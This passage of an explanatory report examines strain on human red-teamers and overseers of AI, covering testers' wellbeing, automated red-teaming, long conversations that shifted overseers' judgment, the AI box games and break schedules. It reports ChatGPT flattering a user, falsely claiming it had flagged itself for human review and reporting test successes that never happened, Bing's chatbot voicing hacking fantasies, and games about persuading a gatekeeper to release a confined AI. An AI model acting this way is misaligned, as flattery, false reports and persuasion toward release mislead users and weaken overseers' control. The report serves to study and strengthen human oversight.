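Other parts of the job are more like routine inspection. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One began the day by reading about new threats, then planned tests with colleagues, ran simulated attacks and wrote a report. Another received a list of four to five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. Working through such a list may be more tedious than disturbing.

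In the mid-2023 survey by Zhang and colleagues, nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on potentially harmful content, with a median of 1.5 hours at a stretch. Most of the 67 people surveyed, mainly moderators and data labellers, spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. Red-teaming was rarely a full-time job then, so testers may now spend more time on such content. One tester already described a team whose weekly sessions were always overbooked.

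### Helping to make the material

Red-teamers have to get an AI system to produce harmful material, whereas moderators judge material that someone else made. The more red-teamers succeed, the more of this material they see, and they may feel responsible for it. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. The researchers call this moral injury, distress that comes from acting against one's own values or from witnessing such acts.

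Red-teaming is easier than moderation in some respects. A moderator may be watching a crime against a real victim, while a tester usually knows that the scene is invented and that their prompts have hurt nobody. Testers can also abandon a conversation, but moderators have to clear a queue. Employers therefore can't use clinical studies of moderators to estimate how many red-teamers will become ill. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that similar risks are emerging in red-teaming, but they did not measure them.

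### Lessons from four other occupations

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, make the fullest case for protecting red-teamers. They use the term "interactional labor" for the repeated cycle of playing a malicious user, anticipating harm and recording it. They argue that employers should treat the psychological risks of this work as a workplace safety issue and protect workers from them, much as a laboratory provides protective suits. They also match each part of the cycle to an occupation that has dealt with something similar.

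| Occupation | What it shares with red-teaming | What a tester could do | What an organisation could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing harmful characters | Think of the character as a separate person; use a routine to step out of the role | Hold debriefings about how the role felt; provide separate accounts or chat applications for testing |
| Mental health professionals | Facing a supply of harm that never runs out | See each test as part of a wider effort to make AI safe; value mischief as a skill | Give each person varied projects |
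| War photographers | Recording disturbing things | Learn one's own signs of stress; imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen | Employ someone who knows the work to notice distress; present testing as bearing witness to harm |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Shrink images and mute sound; look at good things people make with AI | Pay experienced workers to support their peers; tell testers which safety features their work led to |

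Pendse and colleagues also propose a professional association, modelled on actors' unions, that could bargain for recovery time and help contract workers get health insurance. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the faults testers find but may not cover how the work felt, so testers from different companies might still be able to support each other.

Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy and did not measure any red-teamers. Part of their argument is that pretending to do harm can cause distress even when nobody gets hurt. They cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still above baseline, when the learner communicated only by text.

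That experiment is evidence of a short-term reaction during the task, but it doesn't show that people who repeat such a task for months become ill. Asking a chatbot for a racist joke also differs from pretending to torture someone. Pendse and colleagues also cite higher rates of trauma symptoms among veterans who had killed, but acknowledge that red-teamers don't harm other people. A closer comparison is with actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees. Some began to have similar symptoms in daily life, although case reports can't show how often this happens.

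The remedies need testing as well. Pendse and colleagues borrow the technique of stepping out of a role from acting teachers and the imaginary glass from guidance for journalists, but report no trial of either. Most of their proposals are cheap and unlikely to do harm, so a company could reasonably try them now. It should still compare testers who use them with testers who don't before assuming they work.

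### What testers report

Pendse and colleagues take their direct evidence about red-teamers mainly from Zhang and colleagues and from a newspaper essay by two people who had done the work. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote *When Testing AI Tests Us*, *AURA* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, so agreement among these three works counts for less than agreement among three separate teams would.

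Pendse and colleagues also apply some of the survey's findings too narrowly. They cite it as evidence of poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance among red-teamers, but Zhang and colleagues reported these problems for content workers in general. Only four of the 67 people surveyed did red-teaming and nothing else.

Across all 67 people, those who worked longer without a break slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Zhang and colleagues later discussed their findings with 14 workers in workshops. Moral injury was among the three problems these workers were least inclined to call accurate, but only one of them described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops can't show whether testers experience moral injury.

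People who rate AI output without trying to provoke harmful answers also find the work unpleasant. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) asked people rating toxic text about their wellbeing roughly every 2.75 hours. About 62% said at some point that the task affected them more negatively than similar work without toxic language, while 11% said it affected them less negatively. These figures use each person's most negative answer, so they reflect the worst moment more than a typical one.

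Pendse and colleagues note that red-teamers in an early Anthropic project felt positively about their tasks. Gillespie and colleagues describe these workers as several hundred untrained people recruited online. Those who disliked the work may have left quickly, and occasional paid tasks may feel very different from a permanent job. The positive reports are a reason not to assume that every tester is suffering, but they may not represent testers in general.

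### Who gets the work, and what support they get

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support. One tester said they had to look after their own mental health. Employers often gave the testing to people with little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

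A woman at an e-commerce company said that testing for AI-generated pornography had passed from men to women. Some men who were uncomfortable with the work left, and managers reassigned others. The managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. Her account shows how an employer can relieve some workers of a distressing task by giving it to others who find it harder to refuse. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and this account comes largely from one of them, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

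Some organisers have let testers choose topics they can tolerate, warned them about sensitive content, encouraged breaks and monitored their mood, according to Gillespie and colleagues. In an account of its work with outside testers, which Pendse and colleagues cite, OpenAI calls for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students who tested image generators could drop out at any time without consequences and received a list of places to get psychological help.

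People don't always use the help they are offered. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, five of nine red-teamers had used professional support, compared with 43 of the other 58 workers. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough to go, and another said the sessions weren't open to vendors' staff. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called an event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. Stigma, fear for their jobs or lack of time can also stop people from seeking help.

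Informed consent requires someone to describe the risk in advance, and *Locating Risk* (2025) found that company policies and crowdwork platforms rarely help task designers do this. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), workers wanted clear warnings and control over what they saw, while task designers worried that detailed warnings would put people off or make the data worse. The designers may be right, because if a warning drives away the people most sensitive to a harm, the remaining testers may judge that harm differently. But without a warning, those sensitive people might be hurt by the work and quit halfway through, which would also bias the results.

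Distance from the role may also help. Practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that writing about a persona in the third person gave them more psychological distance than speaking as that persona. A tester interviewed by Zhang and colleagues was relieved to use prepared prompts because someone else had thought of them. Neither study tested whether this distance prevents distress. Distance might also make the tests less inventive, since a participant at a 2023 red-teaming event said that drawing on personal experience produced more interesting results.

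*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) used several safeguards with testers who belonged to stereotyped groups, but did not compare the safeguards with each other. It also warns that distress may appear only after a session, so an employer who asks testers how they feel when they log off could miss it.

### How strain could weaken the tests

A strained tester might avoid the worst topics. Something like this happened at the e-commerce company, where men stopped testing for pornography, but other people took over. Nobody has shown that a company missed faults because its testers avoided a subject, though it is plausible. Opt-outs carry the same risk unless someone tracks what testers decline. If all eight members of a team decline child abuse scenarios, the final report may contain no faults of that kind because nobody tested for them.

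Testers might also grow used to harmful output and rate it as less severe than they once did. Companies use severity ratings to decide what to fix, so serious faults could go unfixed even after testers find them. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgment. But that worker was describing long days spent on reports of toxic behaviour, not red-teaming, and another felt both hardened and hypersensitive.

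The best figures come from people who rated online comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had witnessed toxic content online had 22% lower odds of rating a comment as toxic. If half of the people without that experience would call a comment toxic, about 44% of those with it would. People who had been targets of it had 48% higher odds, which would raise the share from 50% to about 60%.

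These results are consistent with desensitisation, but they compare different people at a single point in time. People who see a lot of toxic content may spend more time on sites where it is common because it bothers them less. The raters also answered the questions about their experience after rating the comments, and the rating task may have influenced their answers. Desensitisation is therefore plausible among red-teamers but has not been tested.

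Ratings can also change for shorter-lived reasons. A crowdworker in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that their mood on the day could decide whether they labelled a post as hate speech. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that the order in which people see items affects their judgments. An insult may look mild right after a death threat. Shuffling the answers would even out such effects, but not a change that builds up over months.

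To detect that slower change, a company could collect several hundred old outputs and have their severity rated by a panel that includes some people who don't do this work. It could then mix a few of these outputs into each tester's queue every month, using new ones each time so that nobody remembers their earlier answer. New testers may at first rate everything too severely, then move towards the panel's scores as they learn. If their scores later fall below the panel's, desensitisation is a likely explanation.

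Strain might lead testers to stop early. A crowdworker in the hate speech study found labelling so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes, but taking a break is different from giving up. Ren and colleagues report tests that ended early because managers intervened, which better breaks would not have prevented. After testers broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors, furious managers ordered them to halt the attacks. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win.

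No study has measured whether tired red-teamers give up sooner, but stopping early could make them much more likely to miss a fault. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of exposing a fault. Fifty attempts would have a 64% chance of exposing it, and 30 attempts would have a 45% chance. A tester who misses the fault will report finding nothing after either number of attempts, so a manager needs to know how many attempts they made and how varied those were.

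Some people leave the job. The woman at the e-commerce company said that a male colleague who had resigned before she arrived told her that viewing AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. Others plan to leave because they see no route to promotion, as one worker told Zhang and colleagues. No one has measured how many people leave because of strain or what their departure costs. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had under a year of experience, though the field's rapid growth could explain that.

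Pendse and colleagues suggest that chronic stress also makes testers less creative and so less likely to find unusual faults. They present this as a question for future research.

### Handing the work to software

Automated red-teaming uses one AI model to write attacks on another, and often uses a model to grade the answers. This can spare people from inventing thousands of cruel prompts and reading every reply. One of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to turn each piece of false information into many variants, which let a small team run far more tests.

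But most of their testers did not rely on automated tools, and several said the tools were inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. The complaints about accuracy may be out of date, because AI models have improved a great deal since those interviews. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

People still have to decide what counts as harm and how serious it is, and check the grader's decisions. A grader can apply a rule against bomb-making instructions to a million answers, but it is harder to write a rule for dieting advice that is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, or for a kind of harm nobody has thought of yet. One tester pointed out to Ren and colleagues that people may also have to label disturbing examples to train the grader.

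Pendse and colleagues warn that automation could leave people with the most extreme material. If a tester reads 200 answers a day, 20 of them disturbing, and software takes over the other 180, the tester could work a shorter day or do other work. But if the employer fills the day with disturbing answers from elsewhere, the tester will read ten times as many as before. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will also make the remaining testers less visible and draw money away from their support. Employers who introduce automation should therefore track how much disturbing material each person still sees, as well as how many hours the software saves.

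## Long conversations that changed the human's judgment

A long conversation with an AI system can change both how a tester feels and what they believe about it. An overseer who comes to trust the system too much, or to see it as a person who needs protection, may stop catching its faults even when well rested. The best-documented cases involve an engineer testing a chatbot, a journalist reviewing one, and a member of the public using one.

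### The engineer who tested LaMDA

In autumn 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing whether LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He had worked at Google for most of seven years and had helped develop a method for removing bias from machine-learning systems. Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that when Lemoine talked with LaMDA about religion, its replies mentioned its rights and personhood, and he decided to press further.

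One exchange especially affected Lemoine. He had argued that a robot built to obey people and protect itself was a kind of slave. LaMDA's reply was a question about whether a butler is a slave. When Lemoine answered that butlers get paid, LaMDA's next reply was that it didn't need money because it was an AI. He took this as a sign that LaMDA was aware of its own needs.

By April 2022, Lemoine believed that LaMDA was sentient, and he sent Google executives a document arguing this. Two senior managers investigated the claim and rejected it. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. In June, after Google had put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, he went to the press. Prater (2022) reports in *Google's AI chatbot* that Google later dismissed him.

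Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team who later co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, read a shortened version of the document and saw a computer program, not a person. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, reported that AI researchers almost unanimously rejected the claim. When Tiku asked LaMDA if it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said that Tiku had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the answer she seemed to want. But if LaMDA's answers followed the user's expectations, its claims to Lemoine were no better as evidence than its denial to Tiku.

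It is less clear how much the conversations changed Lemoine's judgment. He was also a priest, and he said he had reached his conclusion in that role before trying to prove it by experiment. No one can check sentience against a known answer, so the case shows a tester disagreeing with nearly all of his colleagues, not a measured error.

### Two hours with Bing

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had tested half a dozen chatbots and rolled his eyes at Lemoine's claim. In February 2023 he wrote that Microsoft's new version of Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week later he talked to Bing's built-in chatbot for about two hours, in an exchange of 10,000 words (The Ringer, 2023).

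Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. After about an hour, it called itself Sydney and said it loved him, and it kept returning to the subject even when he tried to change it.

Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards. In his column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), he concluded that the chatbot was not ready for human contact. He had thought the biggest problem with such systems was factual errors, but now worried more that they would learn to talk people into harmful acts. He did not come to believe that Sydney was sentient, and he accepted that his own questions might have steered its replies. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, thought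 the length and range of the conversation might also have contributed.

Roose's judgment may well have improved, because although he was shaken, he had found a real fault in a product he had praised a week earlier. Distress doesn't show that someone has misjudged a system. A reporter whom Bing's chatbot compared to Hitler told WHYY that he was deeply unsettled, although he knew the chatbot could not think or feel (*Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*).

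Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that its chatbot could become repetitive, or respond badly to provocation, in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company soon limited chats to five turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply, and cleared the chatbot's context between sessions. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it justified the limit on the grounds that long sessions confused the model, not that they affected users.

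Microsoft raised its limits on Bing chats to six turns a session and 60 a day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*), and later to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). Sessions could then run as long as those in which Microsoft had first reported trouble. But it was also changing the model, so this history doesn't show how much the limits themselves helped.

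### Three weeks with ChatGPT

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Their conversation took 300 hours over 21 days and included more than 5,000 exchanges, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, says the conversation lasted 19 days.

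Brooks had previously treated ChatGPT as an improved search engine. It then began to call his remarks about mathematics revolutionary, and he came to believe he had discovered a theory that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He sent warnings to security agencies and started checking for agents outside his home. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it reassured him every time.

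People outside the conversation reacted to it in different ways. The mathematician Terence Tao noticed that it mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with their everyday meanings. Brooks's brother thought he was having delusions of grandeur, but friends who had seen screenshots were enthusiastic, and some came to share Brooks's belief. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic.

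Brooks became less certain when the experts he had contacted did not reply (WAER, 2026). He then turned to Google's chatbot, Gemini. According to Milton, Brooks had asked it leading questions about a week earlier, and it had agreed that he might be a genius. This time he described his work as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. After about half an hour of passing messages between the two chatbots, Brooks accepted that none of it was true. Afterward he felt ashamed and had suicidal thoughts, and he has since sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

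### Separating the causes

Brooks ate little and slept badly, and exhaustion may have made it harder for him to think critically. It probably didn't start the spiral, because he was obsessed within 48 hours. Experiments show that sleep loss can make people more compliant. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda and colleagues asked people to sign a statement falsely admitting that they had pressed a forbidden key. Half of those kept awake overnight signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept. But people can sign a statement without believing it, and the result may not apply to someone tired from a long afternoon of testing.

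Repetition makes claims slightly more believable, as it did for content moderators. Brooks may also have counted each reassurance as new evidence. But ChatGPT drew on the same conversation every time, so 50 reassurances were closer to one repeated opinion than to 50 independent ones.

The evidence for flattery is stronger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's detection tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and praised him as unique in 91%. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Mitchell and colleagues note that users also prefer and trust such models more. But flattery can't explain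 Roose's change of mind, because Bing's chatbot kept contradicting him about his marriage.

Long conversations often involve attachment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. After the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

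These results can't show whether attachment prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the human raters' majority label 78% of the time.

A person may also change their mind because of a good argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Gemini's arguments also helped Brooks. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models on nearly 77,000 people and found conversation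 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Finally, the model's behaviour can drift because it bases each reply on the conversation so far. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave substantially different answers to a moral dilemma after ten rounds of discussion. The *New York Times* gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of up to 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and asked them to continue it. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. Gemini had, however, rejected the same theory when Brooks presented it in a new chat.

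Drift and flattery are hard to separate because the model responds partly to the user's messages. In the logs, chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so. Some of that difference comes from conversations that were romantic throughout. Researchers could learn more by replaying the same user messages to a model with and without the earlier conversation, then asking new readers to judge both sets of replies.

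### How often it happens

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They measured how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They rated the potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

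| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The researchers also looked for actual harm in conversations with moderate potential, so the third row is not a subset of the second. They consider the last two figures lower bounds, since users may never notice the harm or never mention it to Claude. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could miss a belief that grew over weeks of shorter chats.

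About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Where beliefs about reality were at risk, the distortion usually grew over the conversation as users sought confirmation and built on the replies. Signs of actual harm were more common among users who were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

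In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Someone whose judgment has shifted may therefore be pleased with the conversation, so an employer can't detect the problem by asking testers whether a session went well.

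The study comes largely from Anthropic and examines its own chatbot, Claude, so rates for other chatbots may differ. Because it is observational, it also can't show that Claude caused the beliefs, which some users presumably already held.

### The AI box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, ran informal games to test whether a confined AI could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it using only text. One player acted as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who had sole power to release it. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason. The player acting as the AI could not offer real money or favours.

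In 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI against two people who were confident they would not release it, but both did. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two, as he recounted in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008).

Three releases in five games are compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also volunteers, and some may simply have been curious. Releasing an imaginary AI harmed nobody, so a gatekeeper had less reason to hold out than someone guarding a real system. Nobody else can judge what changed the gatekeepers' minds, because the players kept the conversations secret. A human played the AI, so the results don't measure what any AI system can do. The games do show that some people abandon a firm decision after a few hours of conversation, even when they know the other player is trying to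 change their mind.

### Trained overseers

Most overseers have less reason than Brooks did to believe what a system tells them. They have an assigned task, colleagues to consult and usually no personal hopes that depend on the answer. They also work fewer hours than he spent on ChatGPT. The rates from Claude conversations and the patterns in the 19 logs therefore don't apply directly to overseers.

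But training did not keep Lemoine from reaching his conclusion or Adler from having doubts. When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such function. He nevertheless found the claim so convincing when he read the transcript that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability, as he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. His expertise helped because he knew whom to ask, and the company confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability.

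News coverage favours dramatic cases, and many other testers have had long conversations without reaching Lemoine's conclusion. Smaller changes may be more common and harder to notice. A tester might accept a system's account of why it made a mistake, or give a fault a lower severity rating because the system has been helpful all afternoon. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, specialists mostly adopted an agent's view during ordinary work.

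A company could measure this by randomly assigning testers to long or short conversations with a system and having all of them rate the same set of its answers before and after. Comparing a flattering version of the system with a neutral one would help separate the effect of flattery from that of length. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to assume that trained overseers are less at risk than lonely or enthusiastic users, but not that they are safe.

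### What the safeguards can do

Limits on turns most directly reduce the model's drift. They could also have slowed Brooks, who averaged roughly 250 exchanges a day. Bing's first daily limit of 50 would have cut that by about 80%, and the later limit of 150 by about 40%.

A limit on each session is easier to evade. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but most of the messages came from the longer ones. A limit would therefore have interrupted much of the activity, but users could have continued in a new session. Some pasted in text meant to restore the chatbot's earlier personality. ChatGPT can also recall information from previous chats, so a new session is a fresh start only if that feature is off.

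Strict limits on conversation length would also make testing worse. Bing's chatbot declared its love after about an hour, and a tester who had to stop after five turns would probably never have seen that happen. Companies need some people to have long conversations to find such faults.

Written criteria help if the tester sets them before the conversation begins. Lemoine formed his belief first and then looked for proof. Brooks asked for proof, but he let ChatGPT design and run the tests, and it reported successes that had not happened. A better test would have been a message encrypted by someone else, and an agreement beforehand that failing to decrypt it would count against the theory. The AI box games suggest that a rule alone is not enough, because gatekeepers who had firmly decided not to release the AI could still change their minds.

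A fresh reader can notice what the person in the conversation no longer sees, much as a silent second listener can on a crisis line. That reader needs to see the full record and to be asked a neutral question. The LaMDA interview that Lemoine (2022) published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* combined several sessions and included edited versions of his prompts, which made it harder to see how far he had led the system. Brooks was excited when he showed his friends selected screenshots, and Gemini's answer changed when he stopped asking it leading questions.

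Software can do part of this reading. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether a separate AI model could check each message for signs of unhealthy attachment, with the whole conversation as context. Claude and Gemini went along with Brooks's theory when asked to continue his conversation, but a model asked to judge a conversation may do better. A warning also has to lead to action. Adler argues that OpenAI already had tools that could detect how heavily ChatGPT was validating Brooks, but that nothing happened as a result.

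The most important safeguard is to let nobody act alone on a changed belief. If a system has a 10% chance of wrongly persuading each of two people, and they judge independently, it has a 1% chance of persuading both. If the second person relies on the first one's summary, the risk could be close to 10%. Requiring two approvals therefore protects much better when each person examines the evidence separately.

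Google had this kind of separation. Lemoine could argue that LaMDA was sentient, but other people reviewed the claim. One of them, the vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, wrote that he had felt the ground shift under his feet while talking with LaMDA, but he rejected Lemoine's evidence. The separation did not stop Lemoine from going public. Companies also shouldn't use it to silence testers, because a tester who reports something strange after a long conversation may have found a real fault, as Roose did.

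## Hours, breaks and rotation

When a reviewer tires, an employer can bring in someone else or let the reviewer recover. Most rules on working time rely on recovery, through breaks during a shift and rest between shifts. These rules help only if people recover during that time, and they can't make anyone better at the task than they are when rested.

### What a break restores

In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared resting with changing tasks. In their first experiment, 266 students watched small ovals flash on a screen, one every 1.2 seconds. They pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 millimetres from the centre and ignored those at 20 millimetres. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for a little under two minutes with a countdown on the screen. A second group spent the same time watching for the letter O among Ds and backwards Ds, and a third carried on with the ovals.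 Everyone then watched ovals again.

The second experiment had 521 students, longer periods of watching and two more groups. One had to remember letters during the interruption, and the other the positions of dots. The table shows average sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| During the interruption | First experiment, before → after | Second experiment, before → after |
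|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 → 0.931 | 0.860 → 0.913 |
| Remembering letters | – | 0.859 → 0.882 |
| Watching for letters | 0.910 → 0.886 | 0.867 → 0.871 |
| Remembering positions | – | 0.863 → 0.853 |
| Watching ovals throughout | 0.908 → 0.883 | 0.874 → 0.831 |

In the first experiment, sensitivity fell as much in students who switched to watching for letters as in those who never stopped, so similar work did not substitute for rest. In the second, however, the letter watchers' sensitivity held steady, and only uninterrupted watching reliably lowered it. In both experiments, sensitivity reliably rose only after rest.

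Helton and Russell think the results support the view that watching uses up a limited supply of attention. On that view, a break should help more the less it resembles the main task, and the final ranking of the five groups fits that prediction.

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, had reached a different conclusion. Their participants kept some digits in mind while watching a screen. Performance declined steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who also had to recall them occasionally during the watch. Ariga and Lleras argued that a goal fades when held too long and that briefly dropping it renews it. If they are right, an employer could replace rest breaks with a few seconds of something else now and then.

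In *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, Helton and Russell (2012) tested whether brief task switches help people stay focused. Among 498 people, sensitivity fell and responses slowed just as much with the switches as without them.

Longer switches have worked better. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, gave people either a rest or a different, demanding task halfway through a watch. Both reduced the slowing of responses, but neither changed accuracy. Participants rated the other task as harder than watching, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that only rest can restore depleted mental resources.

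*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) compared a three-minute landscape film, three minutes of a demanding colour-naming test, and no break. Accuracy fell reliably only in the group with no break. However, each group had only 13 to 17 people, and the film's advantage over no break could have been due to chance. People's minds wandered more as the session went on in all three groups.

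An employer should therefore prefer real rest, accept clearly different work as a second choice, and not count switching to another monitoring screen as a break. We can learn little from these experiments about how long a break should last. Helton and Russell's second experiment took about seven minutes in total, so it can't show what someone needs after an hour of watching AI agents.

The countdown in their experiments also tells people when the break will end. Helton and Russell point out that people who don't know this may spend the break waiting for the task to restart, so they keep monitoring instead of resting. An overseer who has to watch the alert channel during a break has the same problem.

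### Limits for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers watch screens around the clock, and regulators have limited their hours for decades. The table compares the main limits in the UK with those in the US in 2026.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time at the position without a break | 2 hours, or 4 when traffic is light and sporadic | Nominally 2 hours |
| Minimum break | 30 minutes per 2 hours | No minimum length as of 2024 |
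| Longest shift | 10 hours, or 9.5 at night | 10 hours of controlling traffic |
| Rest between shifts | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Night shifts | No more than two in a row, then 54 hours off | 12 hours off afterwards |

The UK figures come from the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. The decision also calls for a reasonably quiet rest room away from the operations room, and it reduces the time at the position to 90 minutes for controllers who start very early.

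These limits are less scientific than they look. According to the UK CAA's *CAA Policy on Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering System(s)* (2021), they build on a scheme that the authority introduced in 1992 because some controllers were working excessive hours. A company that runs a control tower may propose different limits, but if it adopts the standard ones, the CAA doesn't expect further scientific justification.

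The two-hour limit in the US is also open to question. In 2024, three sleep scientists reviewed controllers' hours for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*. They recommended that the agency check whether one fixed limit suits every facility and time of day. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, wants a 90-minute limit for people working at radar displays, followed by at least 30 minutes away from the workplace.

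European Union law requires air traffic control providers to set limits on controllers' working time but specifies no numbers. The EU's aviation safety agency explains that the drafters could not agree on any (EASA, 2024). In practice, the maximum time without a break averages 90 minutes in the centres that handle aircraft en route and 154 minutes in airport towers.

Those averages come from the best evidence on the subject, EASA's *Study on the Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue* (2024). Researchers collected fatigue ratings and other data from 1,414 shifts and found critical fatigue in 5.6% of them. Each extra hour without a break raised the risk of critical fatigue by 33%, and monotonous traffic raised it by 120%.

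The finding on monotony is a reason to doubt the UK rule that lets controllers work four hours without a break when traffic is light. Controllers make fewer decisions in light traffic, but they can also find it harder to stay alert. A company overseeing AI agents could make the same mistake by lengthening night watches because alerts are rare.

The European study measured fatigue rather than error. European records for 2013 to 2022 contain 184 incidents related to controller fatigue, none of them accidents or serious incidents, but the reports were too incomplete for researchers to test whether particular schedules caused more incidents.

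### Night work

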